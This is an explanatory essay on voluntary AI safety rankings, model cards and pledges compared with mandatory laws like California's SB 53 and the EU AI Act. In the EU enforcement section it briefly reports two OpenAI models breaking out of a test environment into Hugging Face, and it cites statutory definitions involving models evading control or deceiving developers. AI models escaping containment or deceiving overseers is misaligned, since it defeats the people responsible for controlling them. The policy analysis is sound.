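# Voluntary safety rankings, model cards and pledges for AI developers as alternatives to mandatory safety documentation

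## What are these instruments, and what would they replace?

Safety documentation for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a written record of the dangers its developer looked for, the tests it ran, the results and the developer's response. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest current level of capability, because they know things about their models that few outsiders can check before release. A government can make safety documentation mandatory by passing a law that requires these companies to write, publish or file it. The government can also leave the matter to soft law, which consists of norms that set expectations for conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own.

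In AI policy, soft law mostly takes the form of model cards that developers choose to publish, public rankings of developers, and pledges that developers make to governments. Soft law sets no penalty for staying silent, but a company that lies in a model card may still break general laws against deceiving customers or investors.

### Model cards, rankings and pledges

A model card is a document published with a model that states its intended uses, test results and limits. A longer version, called a system card, covers the whole deployed system, including its filters and tools. The developer writes the card, chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. Business customers read it before they build on the model, and researchers, journalists and officials read it too. Few of these readers can rerun the tests, so an error may go uncorrected for a long time. Under soft law, critics can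 only complain if the developer never publishes a card.

In a ranking, an outside body such as a nonprofit, a university group or, in principle, a government scores developers or their models on a common scale. The score is based on indicators, which are single questions or criteria, such as whether a company publishes the results of its tests for biological misuse. The likely readers are reporters, investors, customers and the staff of the ranked companies. A ranker that publishes a wrong score loses credibility, and the developer can respond with evidence. Rankers without their own access have to rely on what developers publish or agree to disclose, so rankings often depend on model cards and similar documents.

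A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that a developer makes, often to a government, without being legally required to. Companies usually help write the text. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, for example, are a 2024 pledge with 20 signatories. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the text probably came out of repeated negotiation with the firms in the weeks before the summit. Breaking a pledge exposes a company to criticism, but one that never signed can point out that it promised nothing.

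Some developers promise pre-release testing, in which they give a government or other outside body access to a model to test it before the public can use it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing in the United States, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain. CSIS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as having testing agreements with CAISI.

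### Safety frameworks and safety cases

Two other kinds of document can be either voluntary or mandatory. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. It typically names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, describes the level of capability at which that danger becomes serious, and lists the safeguards the developer will add once a model reaches that level. The developer writes the framework before it has test results and applies it to successive models.

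A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where an operator may have to persuade a regulator that a plant is safe before running it. The argument starts from a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. For a chatbot, the main claim might be that public release will not appreciably raise the chance of a biological attack. The developer could support this with test results showing that the model lacks the relevant ability, or with findings from people hired to break its safeguards showing that the safeguards keep the ability from users. It would also have to address obvious doubts, such as whether the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out and whether a thief could copy the model and strip the safeguards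 off.

A model card can report a test score and leave readers to decide what it means. In a safety case, the developer has to explain how the score supports the conclusion that the model is safe enough, and readers can see where the reasoning is weak. None of the three American state laws on frontier models requires a safety case. They require developers to publish a framework and summarize their risk assessments, which is easier than proving that a model is safe enough. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a legislative blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the state laws for making companies publish frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate.

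### What the statutes require

The laws overlap with voluntary commitments in what they require. CSIS compared nine texts, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul pledge and a proposal by Anthropic, and found four obligations in all of them: write a safety framework, assess the risks, reduce them, and publish at least part of the framework. A mandate changes the consequences for a developer that fails to meet these obligations.

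California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

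The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

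A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card or model card, which began as a voluntary document, satisfies this reporting requirement if it contains the same information. Smaller frontier developers need to report only facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, so they can comply without publishing any test results.

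Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

California's legislators justified SB 53's requirements in its findings by noting that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. That raises the problem of additionality, which is how much of a change in conduct would not have happened without the instrument. People usually raise this problem as an objection to soft law, but it applies to this statute too. For a company that already published a framework and detailed system cards, much of SB 53's effect was to require it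 to keep doing so.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after California's law, on December 19, 2025, and signed a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's law, with small changes that could matter. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, where California's must describe how the developer "approaches" it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation. Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must also file a disclosure statement, which covers ownership and contact details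 but not safety.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from January 1, 2028. The auditor sees unredacted material, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. According to CSIS, drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act also included third-party requirements, but legislators removed them before the final versions. It is unclear who would do the Illinois audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience.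 The audit tests compliance with the act, so an auditor could pass a company that follows a weak framework.

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider class of models. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, which is the only public document among these. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to meet these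 duties.

The EU duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Officials still learn about some incidents from companies' public statements. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer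 the Act through, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post, as quoted in Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 |
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | General-purpose; more duties above 10²⁵ |
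| Public documents | Framework, transparency report | Framework, transparency report | Framework, transparency report, audit report | Summary of training content |
| Documents for government | Internal-use risk summaries | Internal-use risk summaries; disclosure statement every two years | Internal-use risk summaries; yearly disclosure statement | Technical documentation on request |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay, for systemic-risk models |
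| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

As of December 2026, only California's law and the EU's require frontier developers to produce these documents. Congress has passed no equivalent, and a federal statute could displace the state laws. Their compute threshold is another weakness, because they do not cover a capable model that stays under 10²⁶ operations, however wealthy its developer. ARI calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, since better algorithms let developers get more from less of it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, starting by January 1, 2027.

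### One worrying result, four instruments

In a hypothetical case, a large developer tests a new model, trained above the 10²⁶-operation threshold, with people who have no laboratory experience. Half of them plan a hazardous biological procedure with the model's help, and half with only a search engine. Experts judge 40 percent of the model group's plans workable, compared with 15 percent of the other group's.

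With a voluntary model card, the developer decides whether and how to report these numbers. It can print both, write that the model "provides some uplift" and that safeguards are in place, or leave the test out. A reader of the vaguest version would not be able to tell that the 40 percent figure existed.

A ranking would not by itself reveal the results of a developer's biology tests. If the indicator is whether a company publishes those results, the developer gains by publishing an alarming one and loses by hiding it. That is a sensible incentive, but an honest developer with a dangerous model may then outscore a secretive one with a harmless model. An indicator based on the result itself would avoid this, provided that the ranker could run the test or trust the developer's figures.

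The effect of a pledge depends on its wording. Suppose the developer has promised a government to share dangerous test results before release and to hold back any model whose risks it cannot reduce to an acceptable level. Officials should then hear about the 40 percent result. But the developer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and if it releases the model, the government can object in public but cannot sue over the pledge.

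Under SB 53, the developer must summarize the assessment and its results in the transparency report by the day of release. It may redact details to protect public safety, which could plausibly apply to a biology test, but it must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the risk. The developer could argue that the model only repeated what anyone can find, since SB 53 excludes publicly accessible information from catastrophic risk, but the 15 percent in the search-engine group would be evidence against that.

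The statute still does not forbid release. The developer must follow its own framework, so if that framework requires extra safeguards once a model doubles a novice's success rate, the developer has to add them. If the framework's threshold is triple, 40 against 15 falls short and the release can go ahead. The result is also not a critical safety incident, which requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way, so the 15-day deadline never starts. If the company keeps the model for its own staff, it does not have to produce a transparency report. It would have to give the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, but it might argue that a test on untrained members of the public was not such an assessment.

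In Europe, the same model would presumably count as a systemic risk, and the developer would have to reduce the danger as well as record it. The AI Office could ask for the test data, run its own evaluation, order changes or even, as Gao notes, have the model taken off the market. California's attorney general can sue over a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but SB 53 does not let the state block a model because of an alarming test result.

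## How can a score or a published document change conduct when nobody is penalised?

No official can sue over a missing voluntary model card or a low ranking, so soft law has to work through other people's choices. Someone publishes information about a developer's safety practices, and a customer, investor or official reads and understands it. That reader then chooses differently, perhaps by buying from another company. The developer notices the loss, traces it to its safety record and decides that improving will cost less than losing more business.

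The process stops if any one of these steps fails. Suppose there are four steps: a reader sees the information, the reader chooses differently, the developer notices, and the developer responds. If each has a 70 percent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only about 24 percent. A developer can also skip the middle steps by anticipating them. If it expects a bad score to drive customers away, it may fix the problem before the ranking comes out, and outsiders then never see a customer leave.

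### Who would act on safety information?

Individual customers are probably the readers least likely to change a developer's conduct. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine laws that make developers describe their training data. They expect full disclosures to overload the average consumer, much as the 50 disclosure forms for federal home loans already do. Customers who object to training on copyrighted text also can't switch to another good model if all of them are trained that way.

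Catastrophic risk adds a further difficulty because the buyer bears so little of it. A company that installs a chatbot on its help desk has no commercial reason to pay more for a lower chance of a biological attack that would mostly hurt other people. It has more reason to ask about risks it would bear itself, such as leaks of its own data.

A government can make safety a condition of purchase. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compared four ways of getting developers to protect their models better against theft and misuse, using expert interviews and a study of seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It rated the likelihood of compliance as low under self-regulation, medium-low under an industry certificate, medium under a scheme that authorizes developers for federal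 use, and high under government-enforced standards. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Purchasing power is also limited because a developer that finds the conditions too strict can give up federal business.

Investors and insurers have money at stake, and in other industries they sometimes act on ratings. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of disclosure, notes that many large investors have rules that force them to sell a bond once it falls below investment grade. If enough funds adopted a similar rule for AI safety scores, a downgrade would hurt a developer immediately. But investors can also reward a company just for signing a pledge. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) reports that managers of socially responsible funds have favored companies for adopting a trade association's code.

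In American health care, many insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals that lack accreditation. An insurer that covers an AI developer against lawsuits could charge more if the company has no safety framework. Insurers would find it harder to price the risk of a catastrophe, because they normally work from past claims.

Employees, unlike most readers, often know whether a document is true. Researchers with scarce skills can refuse to work for a careless developer, and staff can object when a model card leaves out an alarming test. Shen and colleagues think complaints from workers and suppliers may be needed to catch false statements about training data, since nobody can query a model to find out what its developer paid data workers.

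Journalists draw attention to documents by writing stories about them. Dranove and Jin report that most consumers do not know that hospital report cards exist, though newspaper coverage seems to help. Journalists can also influence legislators directly. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display hygiene grades, as Jin and Leslie recount in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*.

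There is direct evidence that legislators act on AI safety information. California's legislators cited developers' published frameworks, and the gaps in them, as grounds for SB 53. In Europe, Brando Benifei used OpenAI's own blog post as the starting point for his complaint about the Hugging Face incident. Both used what developers had chosen to publish to argue for requiring them to publish more.

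### Why silence can be costly

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a theory of why companies might disclose almost everything without a law. Suppose that a seller knows the quality of its product, buyers do not, and the seller can prove the quality at no cost. The seller with the best product will disclose, because otherwise buyers will assume its product is average. Once it has disclosed, the average quality of the silent sellers is lower, so the next best seller has the same reason to disclose. This continues until buyers assume that any seller still silent has the worst product on the market. Economists call the process unraveling. Dranove and Jin explain that if unraveling worked perfectly, a law requiring disclosure would only add costs.

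In this example, five AI developers have true safety levels of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. Readers cannot see these levels, so they credit each silent developer with the average safety of all the silent developers. Each developer wants as much credit as it can get. The table shows the best developer still silent at each stage, first with free disclosure and then with a disclosure cost of 25, in the same units as the credit.

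| Developers still silent | Credit for staying silent | Best one's payoff from free disclosure | Best one's payoff if disclosure costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 | 65 |
| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | 70 | 45 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 | 25 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | −15 |

When disclosure is free, the best developer still silent always gains by disclosing, until only the developer at 10 is left. It has nothing to gain by disclosing, but readers can still infer from its silence that it is the worst.

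If disclosure costs 25, the developer at 90 still discloses, because it ends up with 65 instead of the 50 it would get by staying silent. The developer at 70 then discloses too, because 45 is better than 40. The developer at 50 stays silent, because disclosing would leave it with 25 and silence gives it 30. The two developers below it also stay silent, and readers credit all three with 30. The worst developer therefore gets 20 points more than it deserves, and the developer at 50 gets 20 fewer. If disclosure cost more than 40, even the developer at 90 would stay silent.

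The result also depends on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence. If they keep assuming that every silent developer is at the average of 50, the developers at 30 and 10 can hide indefinitely, even when disclosure is free.

A law could fine developers that don't publish. In this example, the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) would have to exceed 25 to get every developer to publish, because the developer at 10 gains no credit from publishing. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the law's $500 million threshold.

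One economic argument against such a fine is that mandatory disclosure can make society spend too much on disclosure. The economist Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that this happens when cost is the only reason sellers withhold information. The argument is strong where the buyer bears the consequences of a bad purchase, but weaker for catastrophic risks, which fall largely on people who never bought the product.

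### Where the theory fails for AI

Disclosure has drawbacks for AI developers. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) expect developers to worry that reports will give commercial secrets to competitors, damage their reputations and expose them to lawsuits. A developer may also hesitate if it is unsure that its rivals will report too. Adding any of these worries to the five-developer example, where disclosure has no drawbacks, leaves more companies silent.

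The theory also assumes that a company knows the quality of its own product. Frontier models often have capabilities that their developers did not predict, and a developer that has not run a test has no result to publish. Outsiders cannot distinguish it from a developer that ran the test and withheld the result. Fair-minded readers will give silent companies some benefit of the doubt, which helps those that are withholding bad results.

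A law that makes companies publish every test result can also discourage testing, because a company can avoid bad news by testing less. Kolt and colleagues raise this concern about AI developers. Dranove and Jin apply the same reasoning to drug companies, which might run fewer studies of side effects if they had to disclose all the findings. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring companies to run the tests as well as publish the results, as the EU AI Act does for models with systemic risk.

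Safety also has several dimensions. A developer may guard well against cyberattacks and badly against biological misuse, and it can publish only the favourable results. Even when disclosure is mandatory, companies may put their effort into what they have to disclose and cut back elsewhere. Most readers also can't verify a developer's claims. Unraveling needs proof, because without it the developer at 10 can say its model is safe as easily as the developer at 90.

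The original theory also leaves out strategic behavior between close rivals, which matters in frontier AI because there are few developers. Dranove and Jin cite work showing that two competitors may both withhold information even when disclosure is free, because disclosing it would push them into a price war. Companies may also stay silent to protect their whole industry. Cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the news would have hurt sales of all of them. The developer of the safest AI model might likewise withhold an alarming finding if the public would take it as a reason to distrust every model.

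Unraveling can fail under much easier conditions. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants decide whether to have their official hygiene grades posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, examined inspections from 2007 to 2013 and found that only 58 percent of those after the change led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less. But among restaurants with an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones, so a missing grade was not a reliable sign of poor hygiene. Restaurants with strong reputations were apparently able to signal confidence by not disclosing.

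### The threat of regulation

A pledge can be worth signing even if no customer reads it, because it may persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. But a company gets this benefit whether or not it signs. Suppose a new law would cost each of five developers 100, keeping a pledge costs each signatory 10, and every signature lowers the chance of the law by five percentage points. If all five sign, the chance falls by 25 points, which is worth 25 to each. But one developer's own signature is worth only 5 to it, so each does better by leaving the pledge to the others. A larger company that would lose 300 under the law gains 15 from its own signature, so it signs anyway. This would explain why the biggest firms in an industry often start such schemes. King and Lenox use the chemical company Du Pont as their example of a firm with so much at stake that it would join whatever the others did.

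According to Nash's study of environmental codes in the United States, trade associations have tended to write them where the public and the government distrust an industry or think it inherently unsafe. The American chemical industry fitted that description in the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, while the unfavorable share rose from 40 to 58 percent. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so an accident at a careless firm could hurt the others too.

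A company that signs a pledge in order to prevent a law has a reason to make the pledge look strong to legislators, which may be much easier than making it strong. If legislators lose interest and the threat of a law fades, the company also has less reason to keep its promise.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence that publishing a score can change conduct comes from the restaurant hygiene grades that Los Angeles County introduced in January 1998. Inspectors already scored restaurants out of 100. They now also issued a window card showing an A for 90 or above, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s, or the score itself for anything lower. Each city in the county could decide when to make display compulsory. Until then, its restaurants could choose whether to show the card, so Jin and Leslie could compare voluntary and mandatory disclosure of the same information.

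They matched inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with confidential sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. They then compared each restaurant's scores before and after it received a card, allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Scores rose by 4.40 points (5.3 percent) where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points (3.9 percent) where it was voluntary.

Customers seem to have read the cards. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. With compulsory display, revenue at A-grade restaurants rose by 5.7 percent, or nearly $15,000 a year on average. It rose by only 0.7 percent at B-grade restaurants and fell by 1 percent at C-grade ones. Where display was voluntary, revenue at A-grade restaurants rose by 3.3 percent, and the differences between grades were not statistically significant. Jin and Leslie suspect that customers misunderstood what a missing card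 meant, because news reports had described display as compulsory without explaining that it was optional in many cities.

Hygiene scores improved about three-quarters as much under voluntary display as under compulsory display, but Jin and Leslie warn that the threat of regulation could account for some of the voluntary effect. Restaurants in the voluntary cities could see a mandate coming and may have cleaned up in advance. Applying the result to AI also calls for caution because, even in the voluntary cities, a government inspector visited the kitchen, decided the score and could close a restaurant with a severe problem. The owner controlled only whether to display the card, whereas a developer that publishes a voluntary model card also chooses the tests and grades itself.

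Inspectors may have become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business, so higher scores do not prove that kitchens were cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions and found that the grade cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study, and people cited the illness result in 61 percent of the adoption debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

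Ho and colleagues also found that the result does not hold up. They reproduced it with the original five years of data, then extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began. Illness then fell sharply across Southern California, including in counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants. When they applied the original method to those counties, they found almost the same "effect". They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

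In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion but narrowed it. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether one county's cards could have cut illness by 20 percent across the whole region at once. That would require the cards to have improved kitchens about as much in counties whose own grading rules had not changed.

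Grades may still improve health even though the 20 percent figure did not hold up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader note that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so better research designs would miss even a substantial effect. There is some evidence for grades from New York City, where the rate of salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state between 2011 and 2015, after the city introduced them, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). But something else may have changed in the city in those years, and the Los Angeles case shows how easily such comparisons can go wrong.

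### Report cards for heart surgeons

The main danger in Los Angeles was that scores might improve without the kitchens getting cleaner, but in heart surgery, publishing scores may have made some patients worse off. New York began publishing death rates after coronary bypass operations for each hospital in December 1990, and for each surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see things about a patient that the statisticians could not.

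A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die. Suppose a surgeon has 90 routine patients, each with a 1 percent risk of dying in surgery, and 10 sicker patients, each with a 20 percent risk. Operating on all 100 would lead to an expected 2.9 deaths. If the surgeon refuses the 10 sicker patients, the published rate drops to 1 percent. But if those patients face a 30 percent risk of dying without surgery, the expected number of deaths among all 100 people rises to 3.9. Adjusting the published rate for patients' risk would fully remove the incentive to refuse them only if the adjustment were perfect.

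Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, designed a study that could detect this. Earlier studies had found large improvements in New York, but they had mostly looked at patients who received surgery, and so missed anyone a surgeon had refused. The 2003 study used national Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to follow all elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had an operation. Surgeons have little influence over who enters that group, because a heart attack is an emergency. The study compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

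Dranove and colleagues found that bypass operations became more common and shifted from sicker patients toward healthier ones. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. According to the University of Bristol's summary of the study, hospitals also gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* describes one benefit, which is that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. They concluded that the harm outweighed this benefit, at least in the short run.

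Doctors' own accounts are consistent with these findings. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. But Dranove and colleagues' own study ends in 1994, soon after Pennsylvania's cards appeared, and they mention anecdotal evidence that hospitals later took steps to improve. Research by Chen and Meinecke, described in Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), suggests that report cards led both to better care and to the selection of patients, but only when the public could see the cards.

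Similarly, if a ranking rewards low rates of dangerous answers, an AI developer can raise its score by making its model safer, or by choosing easier test questions and giving testers less time. A legal duty to publish would not remove the temptation to game the score, because surgeons faced it under mandatory report cards. A ranker or regulator would have to control which tests are run so that developers cannot choose their own, just as surgeons could not choose which patients were included in the heart attack data.

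### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's response to its poor reputation resembled an AI pledge more than restaurant grades or surgery report cards do. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body with about 180 members, started a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, companies had to have a program for reducing waste, for example, but each could decide how much to reduce and how. Some AI safety frameworks similarly let developers set their own risk thresholds.

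Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check them. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

King and Lenox set out two predictions. Supporters of self-regulation thought the program could work without penalties because executives of lagging companies would feel embarrassed in front of their peers, new norms would spread, and members would learn useful techniques from one another. Skeptics expected that polluters would join to look respectable, and that outsiders would find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones once they could all claim membership.

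The results supported the skeptics. King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), in Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, reports that members reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Without that comparison, the members' falling emissions would have suggested that the program was working. Lenox told the newspaper that the study used a sample of 1,500 companies and allowed for differences in plant size and type of product.

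The study cannot rule out that members already differed from non-members before joining. Companies with stubborn pollution problems may have had more reason to join, and their slow progress would then be weaker evidence about the program's effect. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that membership strongly pushed polluters to improve. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats the attraction of bad performers as one of the basic difficulties of such schemes, along with members that shirk after joining and firms that benefit without contributing.

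The program has since changed, and the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party checks. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut their sulfur oxide emissions intensity by 39 percent and their greenhouse gas emissions intensity by 14 percent since 2017. These figures may well reflect real progress, but without a comparison to companies outside the program, they cannot show how much of it would have happened anyway.

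King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation in American nuclear power, where a government regulator backed the industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute could not close a plant, but its members knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could. The institute twice passed its own critical findings to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

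### Three gaps between disclosure and results

Shen and colleagues argue that even mandatory disclosure often fails because of three gaps, each linked to a fallacy. The specification gap is between what a policy is meant to achieve and the information it requires, and the fallacy is that any disclosure will serve the goal. The enforcement gap is between what the rule requires and what companies do, and the fallacy is that companies will comply because a rule exists. The impact gap is between accurate information and any change in conduct, and the fallacy is that people who read the information will make companies behave better.

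Shen and colleagues' main example is California's AB 2013, a 2024 law that requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. A novelist may want to know whether a developer used her book, but the law only requires the developer to say, in general terms, whether its data includes copyrighted material. For most large models, the answer is obvious. She would need a way to ask about her particular book, and no current law provides one. Shen and colleagues find a related weakness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a ranking of how much developers disclose, because it is unclear what each of its data indicators should achieve.

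Safety documents can have the same defect. In the hypothetical biology test from the previous section, a developer could satisfy a request for "a summary of risk assessments" without giving the success rates of 40 and 15 percent, which an expert would need to judge the danger.

Shen and colleagues examine the enforcement of food labels, which many advocates of AI transparency treat as an example to follow. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Vitamin content is also much easier to check than a claim about an AI model's training data.

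AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. California could seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under its general unfair competition law, while a candid description of the training data might help a copyright holder sue for far more. A company could sensibly decide that saying little is the smaller financial risk. OpenAI and Google posted short, vague statements, and Google's covered everything from its advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave more detail, though still too little to protect a particular author or user. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to give away trade secrets and violates its right to free speech.

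A stricter regulator would not by itself close the impact gap. After American law required food companies to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient. Companies risked a penalty for failing to mention sesame but hardly any for mentioning it too often, so the rule left people with sesame allergies fewer foods to choose from. An AI developer could respond similarly to a disclosure rule, by listing thousands of data sources in no useful order or by issuing every model with warnings about every conceivable danger.

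Shen and colleagues propose writing disclosures for people who can interpret them, such as journalists, academics and nonprofit groups. Companies would submit the disclosures in a common format on a single website. Ordinary customers would then rely on these intermediaries to compare developers, as car buyers rely on crash-test ratings instead of studying engineering reports.

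## Could a government rank AI developers by safety?

Crash-test ratings for cars are the main precedent. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran the first tests for its New Car Assessment Program in 1978, on cars of the 1979 model year. By law, new cars already had to pass a head-on crash test at 30 miles per hour. Joan Claybrook, who ran the agency, could not raise that speed without a new law or a slow change to the regulations. But she could crash the cars at 35 miles per hour and publish the results, according to Aaron Gordon's *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They’re Useless* (2021).

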